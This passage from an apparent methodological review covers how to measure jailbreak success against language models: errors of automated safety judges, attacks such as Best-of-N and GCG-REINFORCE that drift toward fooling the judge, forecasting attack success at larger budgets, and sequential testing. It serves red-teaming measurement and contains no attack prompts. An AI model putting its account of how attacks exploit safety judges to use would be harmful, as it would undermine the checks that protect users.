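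Judge errors do cluster in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one automated judge, StrongREJECT, had classified as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement). Four other judges then scored a balanced selection of these responses, half of them harmful, and were only slightly more accurate than chance. Accuracy varied a great deal from one harmful request to another.

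The coin-toss result applies to difficult cases. One judge had already classified every response in the audit as a success, so the audit included few plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had classified as safe, so the audit gives no estimate of missed successes.

Adding judges is of limited help because they tend to make the same mistakes. On responses that all the other judges got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. Owiredu-Ashley requires two of three judges to agree, and Zhang and colleagues count the successes that three judges all accept. Both rules remove errors peculiar to one judge but keep the errors that judges share.

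### Attackers that find the judge's mistakes

An attack can exploit a judge's errors even if nobody designed it to. In Schwinn and colleagues' audit, Best-of-N made up to 10,000 tries per goal. With that many independent tries, a judge that errs on one harmless response in 10,000 would mark 63% of goals as successes even if every response were harmless. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its judged successes that people confirmed.

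An attacker that receives the verdicts can also search for the judge's errors. One of the audited attacks, GCG-REINFORCE, adjusts its prompts to raise a judge's score. On its outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge ranked a random harmful response above a random harmless one 48% of the time, no better than guessing. For ordinary GCG, which ignores the judge during its search, the figure was 64%. This result covers only one judge and one target model, but we would expect it if the attack had drifted towards responses that merely look harmful.

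Errors can also spread from goal to goal. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that extracts tactics from its declared successes and stores them for later goals. If a success was false, the stored tactic may be one that fools the judge, and the attacker will use it again.

### Equal accuracy, unequal scores

For a single response per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected success rate as

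expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true probability of success, TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. In the paper's example, two systems are equally vulnerable (α = 0.5) and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured success rate is 0.60 for the first and 0.46 for the second. Those numbers imply a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. The judge flags both harmful and harmless responses more often on the first system, a difference that overall accuracy doesn't show.

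Stopping at the first success widens such differences. If those false positive rates applied independently to each response, a run of five harmless responses would have an 83% chance of being counted as a success on the first system and a 58% chance on the second.

Chouldechova and colleagues report that two kinds of judge often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of responding safely for compliance, an error that was rare on other models. Another judge flagged responses that consisted only of special formatting symbols. Attacks that append strings of nonsense to a request may also produce more garbled answers, and so more false positives, than attacks in plain language. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target model and each attack. In multi-turn tests, the number of judged responses also matters, because an attack that makes more tries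 will accumulate more judge errors even if the error rate is the same for every response.

### Does a long conversation protect against judge error?

Rahman and colleagues conclude that about 95% of their reported successes are genuine. Their attack allows eight turns per conversation and three conversations per goal. After each reply, a judge returns 0 for no violation, 1 for a violation or 2 for a severe violation, and the first 2 counts as success. Compared with human annotators on 279 samples, the judge wrongly found a violation in 15 of 157 harmless samples and missed 18 of 122 real ones. The researchers estimate the rate of false "severe" verdicts at about 5% and add a tiny allowance for a series of milder errors, which gives a 5.1% chance that a success is spurious.

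The calculation applies the 5% error rate only once per run. But the paper defines its error rates per response and says the human review covered "sampled turns", so the error can occur at every turn. If errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 4.5 turns (the average length in the calculation) has a 21% chance of at least one false severe verdict. The chance is 34% for eight turns and 71% for the 24 replies of three full conversations. Milder errors don't matter here, because a single severe verdict is enough to count as a success. In one published transcript, the verdict goes from 0 at the first turn to 2 at the second.

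However, the 71% can't be right for every target model. The attack's reported success rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 45%, but under these assumptions it would have scored higher even against a model that never complied. Either the judge's errors cluster in certain conversations, or its rate of false severe verdicts on that model is at most about 2.5% per response. The true share of spurious successes is unknown, but there is no reason here to think it is as low as 5%.

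In the same appendix, Rahman and colleagues correct the attack's average success rate of 0.706 for judge error and report a true rate of about 0.70. With their numbers, the correction should be (0.706 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.15), which is 0.80. Neither result is usable, because the error rates are for single responses and any kind of violation, while the 0.706 is for whole goals and severe violations only. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that errors are probably correlated, and that a wrong verdict mid-conversation changes what the attacker does next.

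### Another judge, or the same judge again

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of judging the same responses. They ran 25 categories of attack from Garak, an open-source testing tool, against three models. Garak's own detectors and a language model, Grok-4.1, each evaluated every response. Most of Garak's detectors are simple rules that search for particular words. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, more than half in six categories, and 97% in one.

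A third judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with Garak's detectors on 72% of responses in the 22 unstable categories and with Grok-4.1 on 89%. It matched a human annotator on 93% of 200 samples, which makes it a reasonable reference, though the annotator was one of the researchers. Garak's rules were still more accurate in four categories. Erez and colleagues calculate that a category's success rate could be off by as much as 33 percentage points in either direction in the worst case, where every disagreement pushes the rate the same way.

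Even a single judge may give different verdicts on the same borderline response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five open models, with two versions of the Llama Guard classifier as judges. They compared the usual single verdict with a stricter rule that counts a success only if the judge returns "harmful" in all ten evaluations. The stricter rule lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points. PAIR's success rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

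The difference disappeared when the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness. The difference therefore came from the judge's inconsistency, and doesn't show that the lower figures are more accurate. A judge that recognises a harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time, so the ten-verdict rule rejects many real successes. Monteuuis and colleagues give the number of test prompts as ten in one place and 1,000 in another, so the precision of their results is unclear.

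An inconsistent judge raises the measured success rate in a test that stops at the first success. If the target model gives much the same borderline answer at each of five turns, and the judge flags it half the time, the run has a 97% chance of ending in success. Running the judge at temperature zero makes its verdicts less likely to vary in this way, but it can still repeat the same error.

### Auditing both outcomes and resuming false stops

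A common precaution is to use one judge to guide the attacker and end the runs, and a separate judge that the attacker never sees to decide the reported result. This catches successes that exploit the first judge's peculiarities, but not errors that both judges make. It also can't show what would have happened in a run if the first judge hadn't wrongly ended it.

Human review should therefore include a random sample of the attacks the judge declared failures, as well as those it declared successes. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of multi-turn agents that handle transactions, found that the automated judge detected only about a fifth of the types of agent failure that people had identified. If such a judge reports an agent failure rate near zero, readers can infer almost nothing about the true rate.

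In a hypothetical audit, a tester has 400 runs with a 20-turn limit, and the judge declared success in 200 of them. Reviewers read 50 random conversations from each group. They confirm 40 of the 50 successes and find a harmful reply that the judge missed in three of the 50 failures. Across all 400 runs, these rates give an estimated 160 correctly judged successes and 12 missed ones, for a total of 43% of runs.

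The other ten reviewed successes were false, so their runs ended too early. If the tester saved the conversations, the attacker can resume them with the verdict corrected to "no". If three of the ten then reach a real success by turn 20, they add 12 successes to the estimate, because each reviewed run represents four. The estimate becomes 184 in 400, or 46%. The reviewers should read each conversation from the beginning, because the judge may have missed a success at turn 3 before declaring one at turn 6, in which case T is 3.

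If the tester can't resume the falsely stopped runs, they can use the Kaplan–Meier method and treat those runs as censored at the turn of the false positive. With human review of every declared success, this recovers the true 64.2% for System A and 27.6% for System B. It works for these systems because the judge's false positives occur at random. If the judge errs mostly on the hardest goals, or mostly when the target model is close to complying, the censoring is informative.

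Schwinn and colleagues recommend continuing after the first declared success until there are several for each goal. If each had an independent 22% chance of being real, at least one of five would be real 71% of the time. But declared successes on the same goal often share the same flaw, and collecting more takes more target calls. The extra ones also give reviewers more to check and can't replace their review.

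### Correcting at the level of the run

When people can label only a small part of the data, testers often use a formula to correct the rest. The usual one, the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, solves the bias formula for the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes it in terms equivalent to

true rate = (judged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Both error rates come from a sample that people have labelled, and *Catching One in Five* stresses that they must describe the same unit as the judged rate. System B's judged rate was 51.7%. Correcting it with the judge's 2% error rate per response lowers it only to 50.7%. The formula gives the true value, 27.6%, when it uses the 33% error rate for a whole 20-turn run. To measure the error rate per run, the tester has to resume conversations that the judge stopped by mistake, because otherwise nobody knows which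 of them would have stayed harmless.

The formula allows the labelled sample to contain a different mix of successes and failures from the test. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the formula's average error stayed below one percentage point when positive cases made up 30% to 70% of the labelled data. But the paper also found that the formula gave much wider intervals than a method using continuous scores. When the judge is weak, the formula's denominator is small, so small errors in the estimated rates become large errors in the result.

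Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that comparisons between models are even less reliable. In a test on biology questions, using error rates estimated from one model's responses to correct both models' results led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. One judge's denominator was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3, so the same correction couldn't suit both. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's quality separately for each model before sharing any error rates between them. PPI++, an alternative that starts with the success rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine it, performed better with weak judges.

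Small audits may be too imprecise to settle a comparison. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an audit of 48 labelled cases per side left the corrected difference anywhere between −15 and +20 percentage points. The paper adds that a larger audit would narrow this range but wouldn't show that the judge behaves the same way on unaudited cases.

### Limiting false alarms at every step

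The methods above correct the results after the test. Another approach is to choose the judge's threshold so that false positives stay rare over a whole run. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method for AI agents. A scoring model rates the agent's progress after every step, and the user wants to stop runs that will fail. A false alarm here means stopping a run that would have ended correctly.

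The method needs a few hundred finished runs with known outcomes. From these it learns how likely each sequence of scores is among failed and among correct runs, and calculates

Mₜ = probability of the scores so far in failed runs / probability of the scores so far in correct runs

The user stops the run when Mₜ reaches 1/α. With α = 0.05, the scores must be 20 times as likely in a failed run as in a correct one. If the ratios are exact, a correct run has at most a 5% chance of reaching that threshold, however many steps it takes, because Mₜ is an e-process. In practice the ratios are estimates, so Sadhuka and colleagues also offer a threshold based on the highest value of Mₜ that each correct run reached in a separate part of the labelled data.

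The tests covered mathematics problems, question answering and chess games. On the question-answering set HotpotQA, with a permitted false alarm rate of 50%, ordinary recalibrated scores stopped 61% of the correct runs. The new method with the data-based threshold stopped 48%, and it caught nearly as many of the failing runs (81% against 84%). With the 1/α threshold, the false alarm rate exceeded α at low values of α in long chess games, where errors in the estimated ratios were larger.

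None of these experiments involved red teaming, where the roles would be reversed. A false alarm would be a declared success in a run that stays harmless, so the tester would calibrate on harmless runs that went to the full limit. At α = 0.05, no more than 5% of such runs should end in a false success, compared with 33% for the judge at the start of this section. The labelled runs would have to come from the attacker being tested, with feedback from the same judge, because the threshold would no longer be valid if the attacker in the test had learned to raise the scores and the one used for calibration had not. The method predicts how a run will end, so an alarm might come before any harmful reply. To record T, a judge or a person would still have to find the turn at which the target model complied.

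## Can a small test predict success at a larger budget?

A test with ten attempts per goal can measure ASR@10, but a real attacker may make a thousand. Testers want to predict the success rate at the larger budget without running that many attempts. The prediction depends mostly on the goals where the attack has not yet succeeded, and a small test provides the least information about those.

### Why ASR@1 is not enough

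If attempts are independent and the judge makes no mistakes, N attempts on a goal all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is that goal's probability of success per attempt. Averaging over the population of goals, written E, gives

ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᴺ]

For an invented example, suppose p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 1 and 9. Its density is 9(1 − p)⁸. The average p is 10%, but half of the goals have a p below 7.4%, and about 4% have one above 30%. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)ᴺ and integrating from 0 to 1 gives 9 / (N + 9), so

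ASR@N = N / (N + 9)

The table compares this population with two others that have the same ASR@1.

| Attempts | p = 10% on every goal | Beta(1, 9) | Tenth of goals always succeed, rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 92% | 10% |

Differences between goals can only lower ASR@N for a given ASR@1. Extra attempts on an easy goal are mostly wasted because an earlier one would have succeeded, and they don't help much on a very hard goal. If a tester knows only that ASR@1 is 10%, ASR@10 could be anywhere from 10% to 65%. Narrowing that range requires several attempts on at least some of the goals.

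### How SABER makes its forecast

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, present a forecasting method called SABER. The tester makes n attempts on each goal and counts the successes. SABER assumes that p follows a beta distribution with unknown parameters α and β, and finds the values that make the observed counts most likely. Under this assumption, the probability of k successes in n attempts is

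C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts and B is the beta function. This is the beta-binomial distribution. It allows for luck, so the fit doesn't treat a goal with no successes in ten attempts as impossible.

For large N, the share of goals still unmet follows a power law:

1 − ASR@N ≈ c × N^(−α), with c = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For Beta(1, 9), c is 9, so the formula gives an unmet share of 9% after 100 attempts, close to the true 8.3%. After ten attempts it gives 90%, but the true share is 47%. For small N, Feng and colleagues replace N with N + β + (α − 1)/2. In this example that is N + 9, which makes the formula exact.

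Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unmet goals by 10^(−α), so success grows faster when α is larger. One passage in the paper incorrectly states the reverse. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's own classifier as the judge, the fitted α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM, an attack that appends text written by a trained model, and 0.37 for text augmentation, which randomly alters letters. With ten times as many attempts, about 69% of ADV-LLM's unmet goals would remain unmet, compared with 43% for text augmentation. This explains why text augmentation had a lower success rate than ADV-LLM with one attempt but a higher one with 15.

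The version of SABER that usually performed best starts from the measured success rate at n attempts and needs only α from the fit:

predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α

Feng and colleagues tested it on three attacks, two target models and two judges, a total of 12 combinations. They made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench goals, so they knew the success rates for up to 1,000 attempts accurately. They then drew 100 of those attempts per goal and predicted ASR@1000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 individual errors average 1.66.) These are four of the results:

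| Attack and target model | Judge | Actual ASR@1000 | SABER | Simple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Text augmentation, GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Text augmentation, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 88.9% | 65.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench classifier | 98.7% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

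The simple method treats each goal's observed share of successes as its true p, and its average error was 12.04 points. For example, if a goal's p is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will produce no successes, in which case the method predicts that the attack will never succeed. But the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is over 99%.

SABER's average error might be larger elsewhere, because the actual success rate was above 97% in half of the 12 combinations, which left little room for large errors. The average error was 0.8 points in those six and 2.5 in the other six. The predictions were too low in nine combinations and too high in two. Underestimates are worse in a safety test because they make the target model look more resistant than it is.

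These errors apply only to the same 159 goals. If those goals were a random sample from a wider population, a success rate of about 93% would have a margin of error of about 4 points, more than twice SABER's average prediction error.

### How much testing does the forecast save?

A tester who only wants ASR@1000 can measure it directly by making up to 1,000 attempts per goal and stopping at the first success. Based on the 12 fitted beta distributions, this would take about 130 attempts per goal on average, ranging from about 3 for the easiest combination to about 330 for the hardest. SABER with 100 attempts per goal would therefore save roughly a quarter of the attempts on average, rather than the 90% suggested by comparing 100 with 1,000. For the easy combinations, it would need more attempts than direct measurement.

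A smaller test saves more attempts but predicts less accurately. SABER's average error for ASR@1000 was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per goal and 1.3 points with 200. The saving also grows with the target budget. If the fitted distribution is right, measuring ASR@10,000 directly for text augmentation against GPT-4.1-mini would take about 660 attempts per goal. However, Feng and colleagues checked predictions only up to 1,000 attempts, so their evidence doesn't cover a forecast for 10,000.

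Testers also have to decide how to divide their attempts among goals. The variance of the estimated α is inversely proportional to the number of goals, and extra attempts on the same goal help less and less. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues got the most precise α from about ten attempts on each of 1,000 goals. With only about 800 real attempts in total, ten on each of 80 goals gave an average prediction error of 2.98 points, compared with 3.42 for five on each of 159 goals and 3.46 for twenty on each of 40. (The paper gives this total as 8,000, but 80 × 10 is 800.)

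The beta-binomial fit doesn't need attempts made after a success. If the tester stops at the first success, a goal with T = 7 enters the calculation as one success in seven attempts, and the stopping rule doesn't change which α and β are most likely. But the data are less informative, because a success on the first attempt could easily come from a goal with a p of 30% or 90%, and further attempts would help to distinguish them. Feng and colleagues found that unequal numbers of attempts increased the errors, but they chose the numbers at random instead of stopping at the first success.

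### What can break the forecast

Feng and colleagues tested whether a beta distribution fitted the success counts. Nine of the 12 combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. The marginal one, text augmentation against GPT-4.1-mini with the language model as judge, had the largest prediction error, at 6.05 points. Passing the test gives only limited reassurance about long-range forecasts, because they depend on the goals with the lowest p, and 100 attempts can hardly distinguish a p of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

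Some goals may have a p of zero, for example because a filter blocks every request of that kind. A beta distribution gives no probability to p = 0, so SABER's basic formula predicts that ASR@N will approach 100% as N grows. In an invented population, 10% of goals can never succeed and the other 90% follow Beta(1, 9). The right-hand column shows a plain beta distribution with α = 0.61 and β = 6.13, which has the same success rates as this population at 1 and 100 attempts.

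| Attempts | True success rate | Plain beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 47.4% | 45.1% |
| 100 | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| 1,000 | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 10,000 | 89.9% | 98.9% |

The curves differ by at most a few points over the first 100 attempts, but by 9 points at 10,000. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share π of goals can never succeed, so ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. They don't report forecasts with it, and the tester would still have to estimate π without knowing whether the goals that haven't succeeded are impossible or only very hard.

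The opposite error occurs if no goal is very hard. When every goal has a p of at least 1%, at most 0.99ᴺ of the goals remain unmet after N attempts. That share falls exponentially, which is faster than any power law in the long run. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that injecting adversarial text into the prompt can change the growth in success from polynomial to exponential in the number of samples. It derives both patterns from assumptions about how the chance of a safe response varies between contexts. If an attack follows the exponential pattern, a power-law forecast will be too low at large budgets. SABER's tendency to predict too low is consistent with this but may have other causes.

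A faulty judge can also create the exponential pattern, because random false positives raise the judged p above zero even for an impossible goal. SABER forecasts the judge's verdicts, whether or not they are correct. For text augmentation against Llama 3.1 8B, the measured ASR@1000 was 97.6% with HarmBench's classifier as judge and 88.0% with GPT-4.1-mini, a gap almost six times SABER's average error.

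The forecast also requires independent attempts. An attacker that stores successful tactics, like the one Rahman and colleagues describe, may have a higher p on its hundredth attempt than on its first. A provider may suspend the attacker's account, which reduces p to zero.

Turns within a conversation are even less suitable for this kind of forecast. A three-turn test on the invented "slow" goal would show no successes, so it couldn't predict the 61% success rate at turn 12. Wei and colleagues shortened successful conversations and found that the turns of real attacks also depend on each other. A tester can still use SABER for multi-turn attacks by treating each whole conversation as one attempt, with a fixed turn limit and no learning between conversations. The forecast then applies to more conversations of that length, not to longer ones.

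### Using the attempts after a success

Testers who don't want to assume a beta distribution can estimate ASR@k for any k up to the number of attempts they made. Suppose a goal had c successes in n independent attempts. The estimate for that goal is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of possible selections of k attempts that contain no success. With two successes in ten attempts and k = 5, it is 56 / 252, or 22%, so the estimated chance of success in five attempts is 78%. Averaging this estimate over goals gives ASR@k. Mark Chen and colleagues introduced the formula in 2021 to measure how often a model writes a working program in k tries. If n is fixed in advance, the formula is right on average for any distribution of p.

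The formula gives a more precise estimate than using only the first k attempts. With 100 goals from the invented Beta(1, 9) population and ten attempts on each, the margin of error for ASR@1 is 5.9 points using only the first attempts and 2.5 points using all ten. However, the tester has to continue after a success, which takes ten attempts per goal instead of an average of seven.

Stopping at the first success makes the formula badly wrong. The log then contains one success in T attempts, and putting c = 1 and n = T into the formula gives k / T. For k = 1, the estimate is the average of 1/T, which gave 15.8% for System A's 5% hazard. For k = 5, if every run continues until it succeeds and any success within five attempts counts as 1, the average is 48%, although System A's true ASR@5 is 22.6%. The error arises because the success is always the last attempt, whereas the formula assumes it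 was equally likely to be in any position among the n attempts.

A tester who stopped at success should instead report the share of goals with T ≤ k, or use Kaplan–Meier if the limits differed. The all-attempts formula doesn't work for turns either, because the fifth turn of a conversation isn't interchangeable with the first. The formula also can't extrapolate, because it requires n to be at least k, so Feng and colleagues couldn't use it to predict ASR@1000 from 100 attempts.

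### A lower bound for each goal

ASR@N describes a population of goals. A developer may want to know how long the model is likely to resist one particular request, for example to set a usage limit or decide which requests need extra checks. Davidov and colleagues calculate a lower predictive bound L(x) for each prompt x, such that T is at least L(x) for 90% of future prompts, or another share the user chooses.

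In the invented System B, the hazard is 30% on soft goals and 0.5% on hard ones. If the bound must be the same for every goal, its highest valid value is 2, because 6.4% of goals succeed on the first turn and 11% succeed within two turns. If a model can distinguish the two kinds of goal, it can give soft goals a bound of 1 and hard goals a bound of 22. A bound of 1 always holds and so gives the user no information, which makes the method of little use for requests that often succeed on the first try.

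The calculation has four steps. First, the tester trains a model on one set of prompts to predict quantiles of T. For a prompt x and a level τ, the model estimates the number q(x) that T falls below with probability τ. These estimates may be poor, especially when unsafe responses are rare.

Second, the tester takes a separate set of prompts, the calibration set, and gives each prompt a limit C on the number of responses, which may be partly random. The tester then generates responses to each prompt until one is unsafe or the number of responses reaches C.

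Third, the tester estimates how often T falls below q(x) at each level τ. The tester counts only runs with limits of at least q(x) and weights each by 1 divided by its probability of having such a limit. In an invented calibration set of 200 prompts, each run has a 50% chance of a limit that long. At one value of τ, eight of the runs with long enough limits have an unsafe response before q(x). Each has a weight of 2, so the estimated error rate is 16 / 200, or 8%. At a slightly higher τ, eleven such runs do, and the estimate is 11%.

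Finally, the tester chooses the highest τ for which the estimated error rate is within the permitted 10% at that level and all lower ones. In the example, that is the level with an 8% error rate. The quantile model then gives the bound for a new prompt without generating any responses.

The weighting comes from earlier work on medical and other survival data. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2021) introduced lower bounds for cases in which researchers know every subject's censoring time, even when they observed the event. The method discarded subjects with early censoring times and reweighted the rest. *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2022) let the cutoff vary with each subject's characteristics. Medical researchers usually estimate the probability of censoring, because patients drop out for their own reasons. Red teamers set the limits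 themselves, so Davidov and colleagues can use exact weights. The log must record the planned limit even for runs that succeeded before reaching it.

### How strong is the guarantee?

Davidov and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for any language model and any quantile model, however inaccurate. If m is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the share of future prompts with T at or above the bound is at least

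90% − √((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / m)

With 1,000 calibration prompts, a largest weight of 2 and δ = 10%, the subtracted term is 17 percentage points, so the method guarantees only 73% coverage instead of 90%. With 10,000 prompts, the guarantee rises to about 85%, but it falls to 68% if the largest weight is 10. Actual coverage may be much closer to 90%, because the guarantee is for the worst case, but a small red-teaming test can't rely on that.

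The theorem allows responses to the same prompt to depend on each other, so T can be the first successful turn of a conversation, and the attacker may adapt to every reply. This is a major advantage over SABER. But an attacker that carries tactics from one goal to the next violates the requirement of independent draws, and so does a hand-picked list of goals meant to represent real use.

The 90% is also an average across requests, so a bound could hold for 95% of ordinary requests and fail for most requests of a rare, dangerous type. Calibrating each type separately would help, but each type would then need its own large calibration set.

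The method also does not extrapolate beyond the tester's longest runs. To support a bound of 1,000 responses, the tester must have given at least some runs a chance of a limit that high. A tester could give each goal a 10% chance of a 1,000-attempt limit and no attempts otherwise, which would average at most 100 attempts per goal. With 159 goals, only about 16 would get the long limit, and each early success among them would count ten times. SABER uses the same 100 attempts per goal much more fully, but only by assuming a particular distribution of p.

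Davidov and colleagues choose the limits to reduce the noise. Under a simplifying assumption, they show that the variance of the estimated error rate increases linearly with the average weight. Their design minimises this average within the total budget and caps the largest weight. They tested it with Llama 3.2 on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead to toxic continuations, and it gave more informative bounds than simpler designs. These tests differ from red teaming, where an attacker actively searches for a harmful response.

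### Limits that respond to the conversation

In Davidov and colleagues' design, the tester has to choose each limit before the run. Ending a conversation early because it looks hopeless would be informative censoring, which the weights would not correct for. Fixing the limits in advance can waste a lot of effort, because after five turns one conversation may be close to success while another consists of identical refusals, and the tester can't shift effort from the second to the first.

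*How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, May 2026) addresses this problem with DAPRO, a method that allocates the budget dynamically so that each run's limit can depend on the conversation. Inverse-probability weighting works with such limits if a random draw decides whether each run continues and the tester records the probability. That probability may depend on everything both sides have written so far, as long as it is never zero for a run the estimate needs. If a conversation has a 20% chance of continuing past turn 5 and then a 50% chance of continuing past turn 10, it has a 10% chance of passing both, so a success at turn 12 counts ten times. A success in a conversation that looked promising throughout and was certain to continue counts once. With these weights, both kinds of conversation contribute the right amount on average.

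In an invented test, 800 of 1,000 conversations are still unsuccessful after five turns. A scoring model classifies 100 of them as warm, and 40 of these would succeed by turn 20. It classifies the other 700 as cold, and only 7 of those would succeed by then. The tester has the budget to continue about 400 conversations.

| Plan | Warm conversations | Cold conversations | Margin of error for ASR@20 from the random draws |
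|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for all | 50% continue | 50% continue | 1.3 points |
| Chance depends on the score | all continue | 43% continue | 0.6 points |

Both plans would give the right answer on average even if the scores were useless. A poor scoring model only reduces precision. If it misclassified most of the promising conversations as cold, the second plan would be less precise than the first, because many successes would come from runs with larger weights. Stopping all 700 cold conversations would require even less testing, but it would leave out their seven successes, and the tester couldn't tell how many were missing.

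Maor Lotan and colleagues, a group that includes both DAPRO authors, extend these ideas to tasks that arrive one at a time. In the version they tested, a random draw decides whether the agent runs up to the predicted upper bound on its number of steps or not at all. After each task, the method adjusts the next bounds, raising them after an observed miss and lowering them after an observed success within the bound. Because the bounds keep adjusting, the proof doesn't require the tasks to be independent draws from one population. That would suit an attacker who learns from goal to goal, though the paper's experiments used ordinary agent tasks.

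This flexibility weakens the guarantee. It applies to average coverage over the whole series of tasks, and its lower limit again includes a term for random variation. If every run has at least a 10% chance of going ahead, that term is about 21 percentage points after 1,000 tasks at 90% confidence. In the experiments, with 1,000 tasks per series and an average budget of 25 steps per task, coverage was much closer to the 90% target than the theorem guarantees. Maor Lotan and colleagues also assume that the judge is reliable. If it declares success too early, T will be too small in the calibration data, and an upper bound on an agent's working time will be too low. In red teaming, the same error would make a lower bound on T too cautious, while missed successes would make the target model look safer than it is.

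## How can results be checked at any time without inflating error?

In the invented example, a tester who raised an alarm at 28 successes in 100 goals had at most a 3.4% risk of a false alarm, provided that nobody acted on the count before the hundredth goal. In practice, someone usually watches the results as they arrive, and may want to stop early because the attack keeps working or add goals because the count is one short of the threshold.

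### What five looks do to a 5% test

Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, simulated the effect of checking results repeatedly. In each of 10,000 runs, they simulated 200 tosses of a fair coin and tested the true hypothesis that it was fair. They falsely rejected this hypothesis in 16.5% of runs when they applied an ordinary 5% test after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses and counted any significant result as a rejection. An e-process, a running measure of evidence designed for repeated checking, allowed rejection after any toss and led to false rejections in 3.1% of runs.

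Five separate experiments would have had a false alarm rate of 23%. The rate here is lower because each look includes the tosses from earlier looks, so the five results tend to agree. More looks still mean more false alarms. The ordinary test rejects the hypothesis when the observed rate is at least about two standard errors away from it, and a tester who could keep tossing and checking forever would be certain to reject it eventually, even if it were true.

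Early stopping can also bias results in the other direction. If a developer hoping for a low success rate stops testing as soon as the upper end of an ordinary confidence interval falls below 10%, the model will look safe too often.

### Multiplying by 3 or by 7/9

The remedy started with the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control. The test needs a stream of yes-or-no outcomes. For ASR@10, each outcome comes from a completed run on a randomly drawn goal with a ten-turn limit, and it is "yes" if T is at most 10. Stopping a run at its first success doesn't affect its outcome.

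Suppose a tester wants to test the hypothesis that ASR@10 is at most 10% and would like to detect a rate of 30%. After each run, the tester multiplies a running score by the probability of the outcome at 30% divided by its probability at 10%. A success multiplies the score by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and a failure multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.9 = 7/9. The score starts at 1, and the tester rejects the hypothesis if it ever reaches 20. In an invented test, nine runs produce four successes and five failures, so the score is

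3⁴ × (7/9)⁵ = 23

and the tester can stop and raise the alarm. If the true rate is 30%, the score takes a little over 20 runs on average to reach 20.

The threshold of 20 is easiest to understand as a limit on a bettor's winnings. The bettor starts with one dollar and stakes 2/9 of their money on each run succeeding. The score is the bettor's capital. The odds would be fair if the success rate were exactly 10%, so each dollar staked returns ten dollars if the run succeeds. A success therefore multiplies the bettor's capital by 7/9 + 10 × 2/9 = 3, and a failure multiplies it by 7/9. At a success rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the bettor breaks even on average, and at lower rates they lose money on average.

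A bettor who can't go into debt can't make fair or unfavourable bets profitable on average by choosing when to quit. Suppose the bettor starts with one dollar and quits on reaching 20 dollars, and let q be the probability of ever getting there. Their average final capital is at least 20q dollars but at most one dollar, so q is at most 1/20. More generally, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, several years before Wald's test.

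*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) defines an e-variable as a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the hypothesis. Its observed value is often called an e-value. The bettor's capital is an e-process because it has this property no matter when the tester stops. If the testing budget runs out when the capital is 8, the e-value is 8, which is valid evidence but not enough to reject the hypothesis at 5%. Once the capital has reached 20, the rejection stands even if later failures reduce the capital, because the 5% limit covers every moment of the test.

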